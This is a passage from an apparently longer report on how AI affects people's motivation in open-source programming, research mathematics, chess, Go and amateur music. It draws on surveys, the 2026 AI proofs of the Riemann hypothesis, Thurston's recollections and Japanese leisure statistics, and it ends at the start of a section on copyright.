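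This experiment bears more directly on volunteers than the others because it measured something people chose to do for no extra reward. Participants also rated the slogans lower when they thought AI had written them, so they weren't holding back because they thought AI had done too well. Perhaps they felt that a campaign satisfied with AI slogans wouldn't care about theirs. However, writing one slogan at the end of a survey is very different from maintaining a program for ten years. Nikolova and colleagues also mention a study by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label made people put more effort into a follow-up reading task.

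### Studies that found no loss

Several other studies found either no harm or a benefit. Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, though the effect disappeared within two weeks. They also cite evidence from Finland that people who use AI more are no less satisfied with their jobs and slightly more engaged in them.

Some of the most positive results come from education. The meta-analysis *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* describes Iranian learners of English who became more motivated than a comparison group after lessons with ChatGPT. In *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity*, primary school pupils became more interested in reading for its own sake when an AI tool guided them and generated discussions. That study covered one school, and the classes weren't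 randomly assigned.

These results are compatible with passive copying being harmful, because the pupils still did the reading themselves. AI acted as a tutor, which can help a beginner feel competent when no teacher has time for her. A teenager may become keener to write if she asks a chatbot why her story drags, but may never start if she asks it for a finished story. How often teenagers make each kind of request probably matters more than the average effect of having a chatbot.

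### Paid tasks and chosen crafts

None of the people in these experiments had chosen the task because they loved it. *Understand the Changes in Motivation at Work* suggests that people who do small online jobs may be interested mostly in the money. In that study, conditions designed to frustrate psychological needs did not change these workers' inner motivation, perhaps because they had little to begin with. Novelists have much more, so experiments with paid participants could underestimate AI's effect on their motivation.

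They could also overestimate it. In *Beyond Performance*, a study of 408 participants, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) found that using AI made tasks feel less meaningful, but less so for people who were very satisfied with their jobs. People who love their craft may also be less affected.

A bigger difference is that novelists and volunteers decide what to hand over to AI. The largest negative psychological effects appeared when researchers had people copy AI text or just approve it, and Collett's survey suggests that few novelists would choose to work that way. Programmers also seem to keep the work they enjoy. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) cites a survey by Sergeyuk and others of 481 programmers, who most wanted to delegate writing tests and documentation, which they enjoyed least. They were least willing to delegate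 building new features, which they enjoyed most.

Competition can limit this freedom. A self-published novelist whose competitors release a book a month may feel she has to let AI write the parts she enjoys. Hour-long experiments can't show whether people slowly tire of their work or get used to AI, as the participants in Noy and Zhang's experiment seem to have done.

### What programmers report

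In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) asked 99 experienced developers how much they had enjoyed their latest task with AI agents compared with working without them. The average answer was 5.1 on a scale from 1 (extremely displeased) to 6 (extremely pleased). One respondent, who was on disability, wrote that agents had made it possible for them to program again.

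Huang and colleagues looked for likely enthusiasts by emailing people who had shown interest in AI projects on GitHub, and only 6% replied. They admit that this makes the sample less suitable for measuring feelings. The sample does still show that plenty of experienced programmers like working with agents. These developers averaged nearly 13 years' professional experience and generally wanted to keep control of the design.

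Mali and colleagues asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, to rate 26 statements about programming twice, once for working with AI and once for working without it. The survey ran from June to September 2026. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed | 4.25 | 3.02 |
| I have control over the design | 4.54 | 3.38 |
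| I talk through problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I lose track of what some code is meant to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I write large blocks of original code from scratch | 3.44 | 3.52 |

The drop in deep focus is the most worrying of these results for open source. Mali and colleagues mention that about 73% of the developers in Lakhani and Wolf's survey often or always lost track of time while programming. This absorption is much of what people mean when they call programming fun. The falls in control and in talking to colleagues are also relevant to autonomy and relatedness. The last row is odd because AI should reduce how much code people write from scratch, but some respondents may have counted the AI's code as their own.

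People with at least five years' experience reported a larger change for the worse, with ratings falling by an average of 0.64 points across all 26 statements, compared with 0.10 for people with less experience. The less experienced group had only 14 people, and 12 of them had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had little experience of working without it to compare. If the difference is real, AI may reduce enjoyment more for today's maintainers than for the beginners who might replace them. Nine other respondents, who had never programmed with AI, expected it to be considerably worse than its users found it. They may have avoided it because they disliked the idea.

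Other surveys fall between these two. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), nearly half of the developers disagreed that AI made their work more fulfilling, and on average they were neutral about whether it made them more motivated. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), Vella and Blincoe surveyed engineers twice, six months apart, and matched the answers of 95. They describe growing "supervisory" work, in which engineers direct, check and correct what AI produces. According to Mali and colleagues, the share of these engineers who said AI had worsened their concentration, mental load or feedback from their work rose from 14% to 27%. But 84% said in both surveys that they were more productive.

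The surveys seem to conflict partly because they covered different things. A programmer can be pleased that an agent finished a feature in an afternoon and still miss being absorbed in writing code. Agents probably help people who program mainly to have the finished software and hurt those who program for the puzzle. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes engineers who feel like "prompt monkeys" now that they judge code instead of writing it, and who fear losing their skills.

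Employees may have to use AI whether they like it or not. Some of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed at work had adopted it because their workplace required it. Open-source volunteers can refuse to use it, but those who review contributions may still spend their evenings reviewing code written by other people's agents.

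## Mathematics after AI proofs

A mathematician who learns that an AI has solved her problem has the answer, just as a programmer whose agent finishes a feature has a working program. But the mathematician usually wanted to find the answer herself, and her career may depend on finding it first. Many mathematicians faced this situation in 2026.

### What mathematicians work for

Most research mathematicians are employed by universities to teach and do research, but permanent posts are hard to get. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) describes the usual American route, from a doctorate through several years of temporary research jobs (postdocs) to competition for a small number of tenure-track posts. Candidates compete mainly on their papers, and credit for a theorem goes to whoever proves it first.

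William Thurston, who won the 1982 Fields Medal for his work in geometry, thought credit was only part of what motivates mathematicians. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he describes a "real joy" in learning ways of thinking that explain and simplify. He adds that mathematicians want other people's appreciation, and that most have trouble staying excited about a subject unless some colleagues share the excitement. This appreciation comes from a small group, because a proof is often hard to follow outside its subfield. Status and jobs come third in his account, and he calls the credit that earns them "theorem-credits".

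In Lerner and Tirole's terms, a theorem used to be an excellent signal of ability, because experts could check it and judge how hard it was to prove. It's a much weaker signal if a machine could have proved it in an hour.

### Autumn 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) writes that he quickly declared the release arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics, but had to reconsider six weeks later. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

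On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. The proof took months of expert guidance. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. There was no paper for people to read, and written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

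The same day, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis appeared online, a year earlier than planned. He had written it without AI, and DeepTech reports that he had worked on the problem for nearly 12 years. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours.

### What young mathematicians said

For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), the MIT graduate students Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff asked their contemporaries how they felt about AI in mathematics. They collected anonymous answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, and most worked in pure mathematics.

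The survey was open from 17 September to 8 October, and nearly everyone answered before OpenAI's October release. Respondents had already seen an AI disprove a Paul Erdős conjecture in May, and during September they heard of an AI-generated result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The table combines the survey's headline figure with others that Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, took from the survey's charts.

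| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research, as a result of AI | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The 70% figure counts everyone whose chance of staying had fallen, whether from 60% to 55% or from 60% to zero. Another question better measures how many people were leaving. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only about 8%, roughly 20 people, had decided to do so. Most were still undecided. As in open source, intentions may be a poor guide to behaviour, so applications for doctoral places and postdocs this winter should be more informative.

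### Careers or enjoyment

The fall in motivation could come from fear of having no career or from the work becoming less enjoyable. A guaranteed job would ease that fear but might not make the work more enjoyable. Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of the free-text answers, chosen at random, and these include many examples of both.

The career fears are mostly about money and how committees will judge people. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between a $40,000 postdoc and $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor. Another feared that employers would expect dozens of papers from each candidate, "cranked out by people that don't fully understand them". A third asked how a hiring committee would know she was clever if an AI could replicate her papers. Access to AI also costs money. DeepTech reports that about 17% of respondents had ChatGPT's $200-a-month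 plan, and 62% of those who answered a question about paying for subscriptions said they used their own money.

Many respondents were afraid that someone using AI would reach their result first. One group showed a visiting student a problem it had agreed to work on largely without AI, and the visitor later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Another respondent had already dropped at least two projects because working on a publicly known conjecture felt too risky. Some had stopped talking about unfinished work, and one wrote that you can no longer list open problems at the end of a paper. This hurts people's enjoyment of mathematics as well as their careers, because talking about unfinished work is one of the pleasures Thurston describes. One respondent was now afraid to share ongoing work, "which I love doing".

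Other answers are directly about enjoyment. One person spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, saw an AI immediately find a much shorter one, and decided to stop doing that kind of work. Another used AI to settle several questions and was excited to see the answers, but missed the struggle, which had been fun and led to deep understanding. A third compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can cross it and see that every plank is solid, but you have never touched the rock in the valley and don't know why the bridge is there.

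The best evidence that enjoyment matters separately from having a job comes from a question about "proof digestion", which means explaining machine-checked proofs through talks, surveys and textbooks. Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if this became the main creative task. More than half said no, according to DeepTech. Such careers would exist in this scenario, so a "no" suggests that a job alone wouldn't be enough. But some respondents doubted that anyone would fund this work, which may have affected their answers.

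That result is surprising at first, because respondents' favourite aspects of mathematics were understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. Perhaps they value understanding most when they have worked it out themselves. One respondent felt insulted when professors handed over AI proofs to check, because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". Hosanagar and Ahn's students were likewise least satisfied when they could only approve or reject what ChatGPT wrote.

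Some people were still enthusiastic. With AI, some got stuck less often, learned from papers faster, or had more time to think about the overall shape of an argument. One didn't mind AI taking over the search for new results: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another thought it illogical to quit because of AI if mathematics is beautiful in itself.

### Who answered, and what else was going on

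Brandenberger and colleagues warn that their survey isn't rigorous. They spread the form through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so there is no response rate, and people upset about AI had more reason to fill it in. If people whose chance of staying had fallen were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be about 54% instead of 70%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 44%. The 70% figure could easily be too high, but the worry would be rare only if worried people were far more likely to respond than others.

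The fall may also have had causes other than AI. The question about staying in academic mathematics didn't mention AI, although the rest of the survey was mostly about it, and American universities had other problems. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Harvard had announced a hiring freeze in March 2025, and that the dean of science got new posts approved during it by proposing themed searches, at least five of them related to AI. Both the freeze and the focus on AI could reasonably discourage a young mathematician who wants nothing to do with AI. However, the freeze was 18 months old by the time of the survey, and the question asked about the last couple of months, when the news was mostly about AI.

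Asking mathematicians with permanent jobs whether they have lost motivation too would help separate the causes. If they have, fear for their careers can't be the main reason. Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, invites mathematicians to describe their feelings about AI and their position in the profession and the economy. The answers are public and come from volunteers, so they can't show how common each feeling is, but they could show whether tenured mathematicians describe the same loss of pleasure.

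### Paying credit for understanding

Some institutions are trying to make credit depend less on having produced a proof. The clearest experiment is at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The field is close to mathematics, and conference papers in it count heavily towards getting a job. STOC changed its policies because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them, so they may be unable to answer basic questions when they present their work.

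STOC 2027 allows each author at most five submissions. Every submission is public and carries its authors' names, partly so that people have to stand behind their work. Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the ideas. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

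The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without the new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665, so submissions roughly doubled even with limits. Brandenberger and colleagues included theoretical computer scientists in their survey, so motivation seems to be falling in the same field where output is rising. This would make sense if people are writing more papers because they are afraid of falling behind.

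At 25 minutes each, the videos would take nearly 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. That is manageable, though it is more time than most literary magazines can spare to check a suspicious story. Explaining a proof for 25 minutes is also harder than submitting one. But an author can rehearse a script that an AI helped to write, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. The rule may penalise people who understand their work well but speak badly on camera.

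Hiring committees can test candidates better by talking with them. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number from before. Committees would also test how thoroughly candidates understand these works, for instance by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, similarly want hiring to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. They expect an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records to give way to one that values judgement, communication and deep understanding.

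Limiting the number of works removes much of the reason to mass-produce papers, which Fortnow points out people did before AI. The cut-off date is harder on beginners. Somebody who finished a doctorate in 2024 can submit everything she wrote before July 2026, while somebody who started one this autumn will never have a paper from before the cut-off. New fiction writers without a book published before ChatGPT have the same problem.

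Judging people by their understanding also doesn't create jobs. DeepTech reports that in October the Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced $15 million in grants for activities such as workshops and checking AI-assisted results. A commenter on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog objected that this would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and that most of it would be spent on checking the AI companies' output and learning their tools.

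### How Thurston emptied a field

Before AI, mathematicians had already left a field when faced with an overwhelming human competitor. Thurston began his career in the theory of foliations, which studies ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. The subject was fashionable, and he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, he recalls, people were leaving. Mathematicians advised one another not to go into foliations because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying it, and he soon moved on as well.

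He thought the subject still had good questions. He blamed his papers, which were hard to learn from because they recorded his conclusions and assumed a background that most readers lacked. He also blamed his assumption that people wanted answers, when they also wanted personal understanding and, in a system driven by credit, theorems of their own to prove.

He behaved differently in his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that all such spaces break up into pieces with a regular geometry, and proved it for a large class of them. But he put most of his effort into teaching people the ideas behind the proof. Every couple of months he sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200, and he was deliberately slow to publish everything he could prove. This left other people room to find their own proofs and earn credit, and the subject flourished.

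This is Thurston's own recollection, with no counts of who left or why. He also had a reason to present his second approach favourably. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for announcing a great insight without publishing a complete proof. Still, his story fits what happened in 2026 fairly well. One respondent in Brandenberger and colleagues' study was held up for several weeks by an AI-generated paper so unclear that the main theorem was hard to identify, and none of its human authors could explain much. This is a worse version of Thurston's first problem, because people could ask Thurston to explain his work.

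*Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) cites an interpretation of the foliations story in which mathematicians choose problems partly by whether they can count on a "contact of minds" with an audience. If this is right, people may avoid a subject where a machine produces results faster than anyone can absorb them, even if good problems remain.

The comparison with Thurston is weakest on how to fix the problem. People who left foliations could work on something else, whereas AI is advancing across most of mathematics at once. Thurston could also leave theorems for others because few people could have proved them quickly. If an AI company held back a proof today, the problem would stay open only until someone solved it with another publicly available model. Companies could still follow Thurston's example in explaining their results properly.

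### Theorems or understanding

Whether mathematics suffers if people lose the motivation to do it depends on what mathematics is for. One view is that its purpose is to produce theorems. An engineer or a cryptographer often needs to know only that a statement is true, and Thurston himself accepted that people sometimes want a result they can quote without learning the proof. A proof checked in Lean serves this purpose well. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, thought Thurston's account neglected reliability and the written record, and machines are now very good at providing both.

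On this view, a field needs motivated people only as long as they help to produce results. Alpöge's guidance mattered for the Riemann hypothesis, but most of OpenAI's October results needed little more than somebody to state the problem. Thurston believed that when people left foliations in the 1970s, important developments were delayed because there was nobody else to make them. Today a machine could make them. Mathematicians might still prove theorems for pleasure, as people still play chess against one another even though computers are stronger, but nobody else would depend on them to do it.

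Thurston wrote of mathematicians, "What we are producing is human understanding." He gave the example of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. A computer did much of the proof, and he thought people objected mainly because they still wanted to understand why the theorem was true. In a 2010 comment quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he also wrote that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians". If he was right, a machine can't produce this understanding on its own, because somebody has to want to learn the mathematics.

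The reaction to the Riemann proof supports Thurston's view of what mathematicians want. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) welcomed the proof and wrote that people who do mathematics for personal glory are in the wrong place or time, but those who want to understand have much to look forward to. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a 164-page guide to the proof a day after the announcement, and had expanded it to 265 pages a day later. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes as work in progress the guide, which reduces the central step to thirteen statements that it doesn't yet prove.

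Persiflage's advice is easier to follow with a permanent job. Several young respondents were tired of hearing it from tenured professors, and one doubted that anyone would fund efforts to explain proofs on a large scale. Universities will need mathematics teachers for some time, which gives the profession a few years to adapt. But if research posts disappear, fewer people will spend the years it takes to understand a hard proof. One respondent predicted that AI would reduce people's collective understanding of mathematics even if it could answer every question.

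Beginners may also lose the problems they learn on. Another respondent's first paper came about because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations, which an AI could do now. The respondent learned a lot from the work and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate, and so wanted professors to keep giving students such projects even when ChatGPT could finish them. Open-source mentors also have to choose whether to keep "good first issues" for beginners. The case for reserving such tasks is stronger in mathematics if the goal is understanding, because a problem that teaches a student something is still worthwhile even if a machine could have solved it sooner.

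AI can help people understand proofs as well as replace the work of finding them. Rubinstein wrote his guide with three AI systems, and some students said they could now get answers to their questions about papers without waiting for an adviser. As explanations improve, learning a proof should take less time, though a reader still has to want to learn it. When the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the Riemann proof in Cambridge, the lecture theatre was packed, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The turnout showed plenty of curiosity, though attending an hour's lecture takes much less effort than years of study.

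## Chess, Go and home music-making

Chess is still growing about a quarter of a century after machines became stronger than human players, so people who doubt that AI will discourage anyone from writing, programming or doing mathematics often cite it. Machines also changed Go and home music-making before ChatGPT, and those cases are less reassuring.

### Chess since Deep Blue

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. By the early 2000s, top players said they could no longer beat the leading engines (chess-playing programs) even on an ordinary PC, according to Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*. The gap has since become enormous. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* puts the engine Stockfish above 3,600 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and the best human at 2,839 in August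 2025. The weaker side's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

where $d$ is the difference in ratings. A difference of 761 gives about 0.012, or two or three draws in a hundred games. This is only a rough guide, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

People still play chess against one another, although anyone can download a free engine that is a far stronger opponent. The online chess site Chess.com had one million members in 2010 and ten million in 2014 (*Chess Stats*). Membership grew from 100 million in December 2022 to 250 million in early 2026 (*Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*, 2026). Those totals count everyone who ever registered, so daily use is a better measure. In the first quarter of 2026 the site averaged 9.7 million users a day, 18% more than a year earlier, though only about 4% of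 the membership (*The Board Report*, 2026). On 17 February, people played 23 million games against one another on the site (*State of Chess*, 2026).

Some of this growth may have come from club players moving online. Chess.com links the growth to human stars such as Gukesh Dommaraju, whose 2024 world title coincided with a chess boom in India, and Judit Polgar, the subject of a Netflix documentary.

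Engines have also helped people learn. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study which found that West German players, who could buy chess computers in the 1980s, improved more in that decade than Soviet players, who couldn't. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster, at 15 and a half, lasted until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. The internet spread over the same period, so the change can't be attributed to engines alone. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s.

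### What chess players earn

A few players win a great deal of prize money. Magnus Carlsen won $1,455,276 in 2025, more than anyone else, according to Firstpost. The Bridge counted only 17 players who won more than $100,000 in 2024. The world chess federation, FIDE, budgeted for income of €18.85 million in 2026, up from €13.17 million, mainly because it expected more from events (FIDE's *Building the future of chess far from the spotlight* (2026)). Part of that increase may come from the Chess Olympiad, which last took place in 2024 and was next due in September 2026.

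Professional chess pays poorly even just below the top level. In August 2026 Nikita Vitiugov, England's highest-rated player at 2666, said he had effectively quit professional chess because it isn't profitable below 2700, particularly in London. World Chess' *'Below 2700, Chess Doesn't Pay'* also quotes him as saying that he had enjoyed making progress more than playing, and had realised he would make no more progress. *'Being A Chess Professional (In Europe) Sucks'* (2025) reports that the Austrian grandmaster Blohberger made about €30,000 in 2024, at most half of it from playing. He thought making videos and other content was the best way to earn a living from chess.

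Neither man's reported complaint is about engines, and the low pay can't be attributed to engines without comparable income figures from before 1997. But chess shows that a hobby can boom while very few people make a living competing in it.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

Go players kept their lead over machines until March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee submitted his retirement letter on 19 November 2019, aged 36, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He said that even if he became number one through frantic efforts, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019).

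This is close to what Vitiugov said. Both men lost interest when they could no longer reach the standing they were playing for, though only Lee blamed a machine. Most professionals never expect to be the best in the world, so they lose less when a program becomes unbeatable.

Lee's later explanations were more about the game itself. In 2020 he said AI had made him question whether Go was that valuable, and in 2024 he said he had retired because he no longer enjoyed it. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports his view that people have lost much of their awe of originality. This year he told MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted in the forum thread *Article*; smatovic, 2026). He may have come to see his reasons differently over time, but his account includes both a loss of enjoyment and a loss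 of credit for original ideas. He isn't hostile to AI, though, and in March he demonstrated a Go program for a startup and said that AI teaching could make the game easier to take up (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*).

### Whether Go players only copy

If Lee is right about the answer key, professionals' moves should have become better but less original. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this on more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used the program KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo preferred. The smaller the difference, the better the human's decision. They also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records.

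The quality of play had hardly changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. New moves also came earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues then estimated how the two were related:

$$\text{quality} = 0.598A - 0.608N + 0.515(A \times N) + \ldots$$

Here $A$ is 1 for moves made after superhuman programs arrived, $N$ is 1 for a new move, and the remaining terms control for the player and the stage of the game. Familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11. Before these programs, a new move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one, compared with 0.09 points worse afterwards.

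Memorising the program's moves doesn't fully explain the improvement. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these got better too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, though by then 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred moves. However, these tests would count a move as the player's own even if she had memorised it from a different program or as KataGo's second choice.

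There is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Bilalić and colleagues describe another study by Shin and others, in which Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers did.

Lee's complaint still has some support. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as a program. Players can break with human tradition earlier while all moving towards the machine's style. Shin and colleagues also measured how well professionals played, which doesn't show whether they enjoyed playing.

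### Fewer Go players in Japan

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* calls the programs a boon to Go, partly because Lee's defeat made the game better known. Japanese government surveys suggest otherwise, at least for Japan. The table shows how many people played each game, in person or online, as given in *日本棋院経営改革委員会中間報告概要* (2025), a report by Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main Go association. Programs now also beat the best humans at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

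| Year | Go players | Change over five years | Shogi players | Change over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2.05 million | | 4.42 million | |
| 2011 | 1.53 million | −25% | 3.93 million | −11% |
| 2016 | 1.40 million | −8% | 3.63 million | −8% |
| 2021 | 1.05 million | −25% | 3.37 million | −7% |

Go lost players as quickly between 2006 and 2011, well before AlphaGo, as between 2016 and 2021. The pandemic probably explains some of the later decline. Japan Productivity Center's *レジャー白書2026* (2026), a leisure survey, found that the average person took part in 12.3 activities in 2019 and 9.7 in 2021. Shogi's slower decline also suggests that strong programs don't drive players away by themselves. AI may have added to Go's losses, but these figures give little reason to think it was the main cause.

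The association has also run deficits for most of the past 30 years, partly because the number of active and retired professionals it pays has grown from 308 to 426 since 1985. They now receive more than half of its income. Its marketing is aimed mostly at people who already play well, according to the report. Beginners may not be hard to find, since 2.6% of people in the leisure survey wanted to play Go but only 1.0% had done so in 2025.

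### Sousa's prediction

John Philip Sousa, the American bandleader and march composer, made one of the best-known predictions that a machine would stop people practising an art. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (Sousa, 1906), he attacked the phonograph and the player piano, which plays itself from a roll of perforated paper. He argued that a child who can hear music at home without effort becomes indifferent to practice, and that it was "simply a question of time" before amateurs and their teachers disappeared. He also thought that playing spread by imitation. Parents used to send for the music teacher when the child across the way began lessons, he wrote, but now they bought a rival player piano. Lerner and Tirole similarly argue that programmers join projects they expect others to join.

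Sousa argued separately that composers might lose "all incentive to further creative work" if manufacturers continued to pay them nothing for rolls and records. He admitted his personal interest. *John Philip Sousa and “The Menace of Mechanical Music”* (Warfield, 2009) describes the essay as part of a campaign for the copyright revision that Congress passed in 1909, and notes that Sousa's own band made many recordings.

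That revision gave composers a right to payment for recordings, so nobody found out whether they would have kept composing without it. The fact that people still compose doesn't show that Sousa was wrong about incentives.

His prediction about amateurs is easier to check. American piano sales peaked around 1909 and had collapsed by the early 1930s, which seems to support him, although many of those pianos were player pianos, and radio and the Depression also cut sales. Amateurs didn't disappear. In the Japanese leisure survey, which covered 3,279 people aged 15 to 79, 6.5% had played a Western instrument in 2025, on average 45 times, and 9.2% wanted to play or to go on playing. The two groups overlap. About five times as many people listened to music as played it, and 19% sang karaoke, with a machine providing the accompaniment.

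We can't tell from one modern survey whether more people would play if nobody had invented recording. Some probably would, because in 1906 a family without a machine had to play if it wanted music at home. Recordings removed that reason to play but not the pleasure of playing. AI agents may do the same to programming. More than half of the developers in Lakhani and Wolf's survey wrote open-source code partly because they needed the software, and many people with that need can now ask an agent to write it.

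The phonograph is an imperfect comparison for AI because it played music that people had composed and performed. Amateurs lost listeners to professional musicians, but a chatbot can replace professionals too.

### Contests and useful products

Chess players are protected from being replaced by engines because spectators want to see which of two people wins. Nobody needs the moves for anything else, so a tournament can exclude engines without making anyone worse off. Most people who use a program, by contrast, only want it to work. If an agent can write it as well as a volunteer can, reserving the job for people would make users worse off, and most of them would notice no benefit.

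Open source could keep its hobbyists, as chess has, and still be in trouble. A chess player who takes the summer off affects only her opponents, but when a maintainer does, faults in other people's software may go unfixed.

Fiction falls somewhere between. Readers who follow a particular novelist, or who object when they learn that AI wrote a book, care who made it, much as chess fans do. Someone who borrows a romance for a train journey may care only whether she enjoys it. No federation decides who may sell novels, so machine-written books compete with human-written ones for the same money. As a hobby, though, writing fiction may last as well as playing an instrument. In the Japanese survey, 4.1% of people had written stories or poems in 2025, about as many as had played shogi, and presumably few of the writers did it for a living.

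Research mathematics is in one respect more exposed to AI than chess is, because once a machine has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it. Two people can still start a new game of chess however many games Stockfish has won. This is why mathematicians' fears for their careers have no close parallel among chess players. Learning mathematics is more like playing the piano, since people can enjoy coming to understand something that others already understand.

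### Cheating with engines

Secretly copying an engine's moves causes the same loss of credit as submitting a chatbot's story. In June 2026, Chess.com closed 148,623 accounts for breaking its fair-play rules, including 18 belonging to titled players (*Bears, Bullet, Brilliant*, 2026), down from 163,856 closures in May (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026). The June figures also include over a million reports, about seven for each closed account. Several reports may concern the same cheat, and some cheats must escape detection, but people probably suspect many honest players too. Even so, the number of people playing has kept rising.

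The damage done by cheating is easier to repair in chess than in fiction. In June the site refunded 46 million rating points, or about 310 for every account it closed. A writer who lost her place in a magazine to a machine-written story gets nothing comparable. A chess player under suspicion can also play in person while an arbiter watches, but nobody can supervise a novelist for the two years it takes her to write a book.

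Investigators can look for cheating by comparing a player's moves with an engine's, but cheating may get harder to detect as honest players learn from engines and play more like them. AI-text detectors could likewise wrongly flag writers who have picked up a chatbot's style. Arbiters can't help with the loss Lee described. A professional who plays a move she learned from a program has broken no rule, but people watching can't tell whether she thought of it herself.

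## Copyright rulings and payment schemes

Sousa's campaign for composers succeeded in 1909, and authors are now making a similar argument in American courts. They argue that AI companies weakened the incentive to write by copying their books without paying and building machines that compete with them. Others propose paying writers and programmers directly for what they have lost to AI.

### Copyright as an incentive

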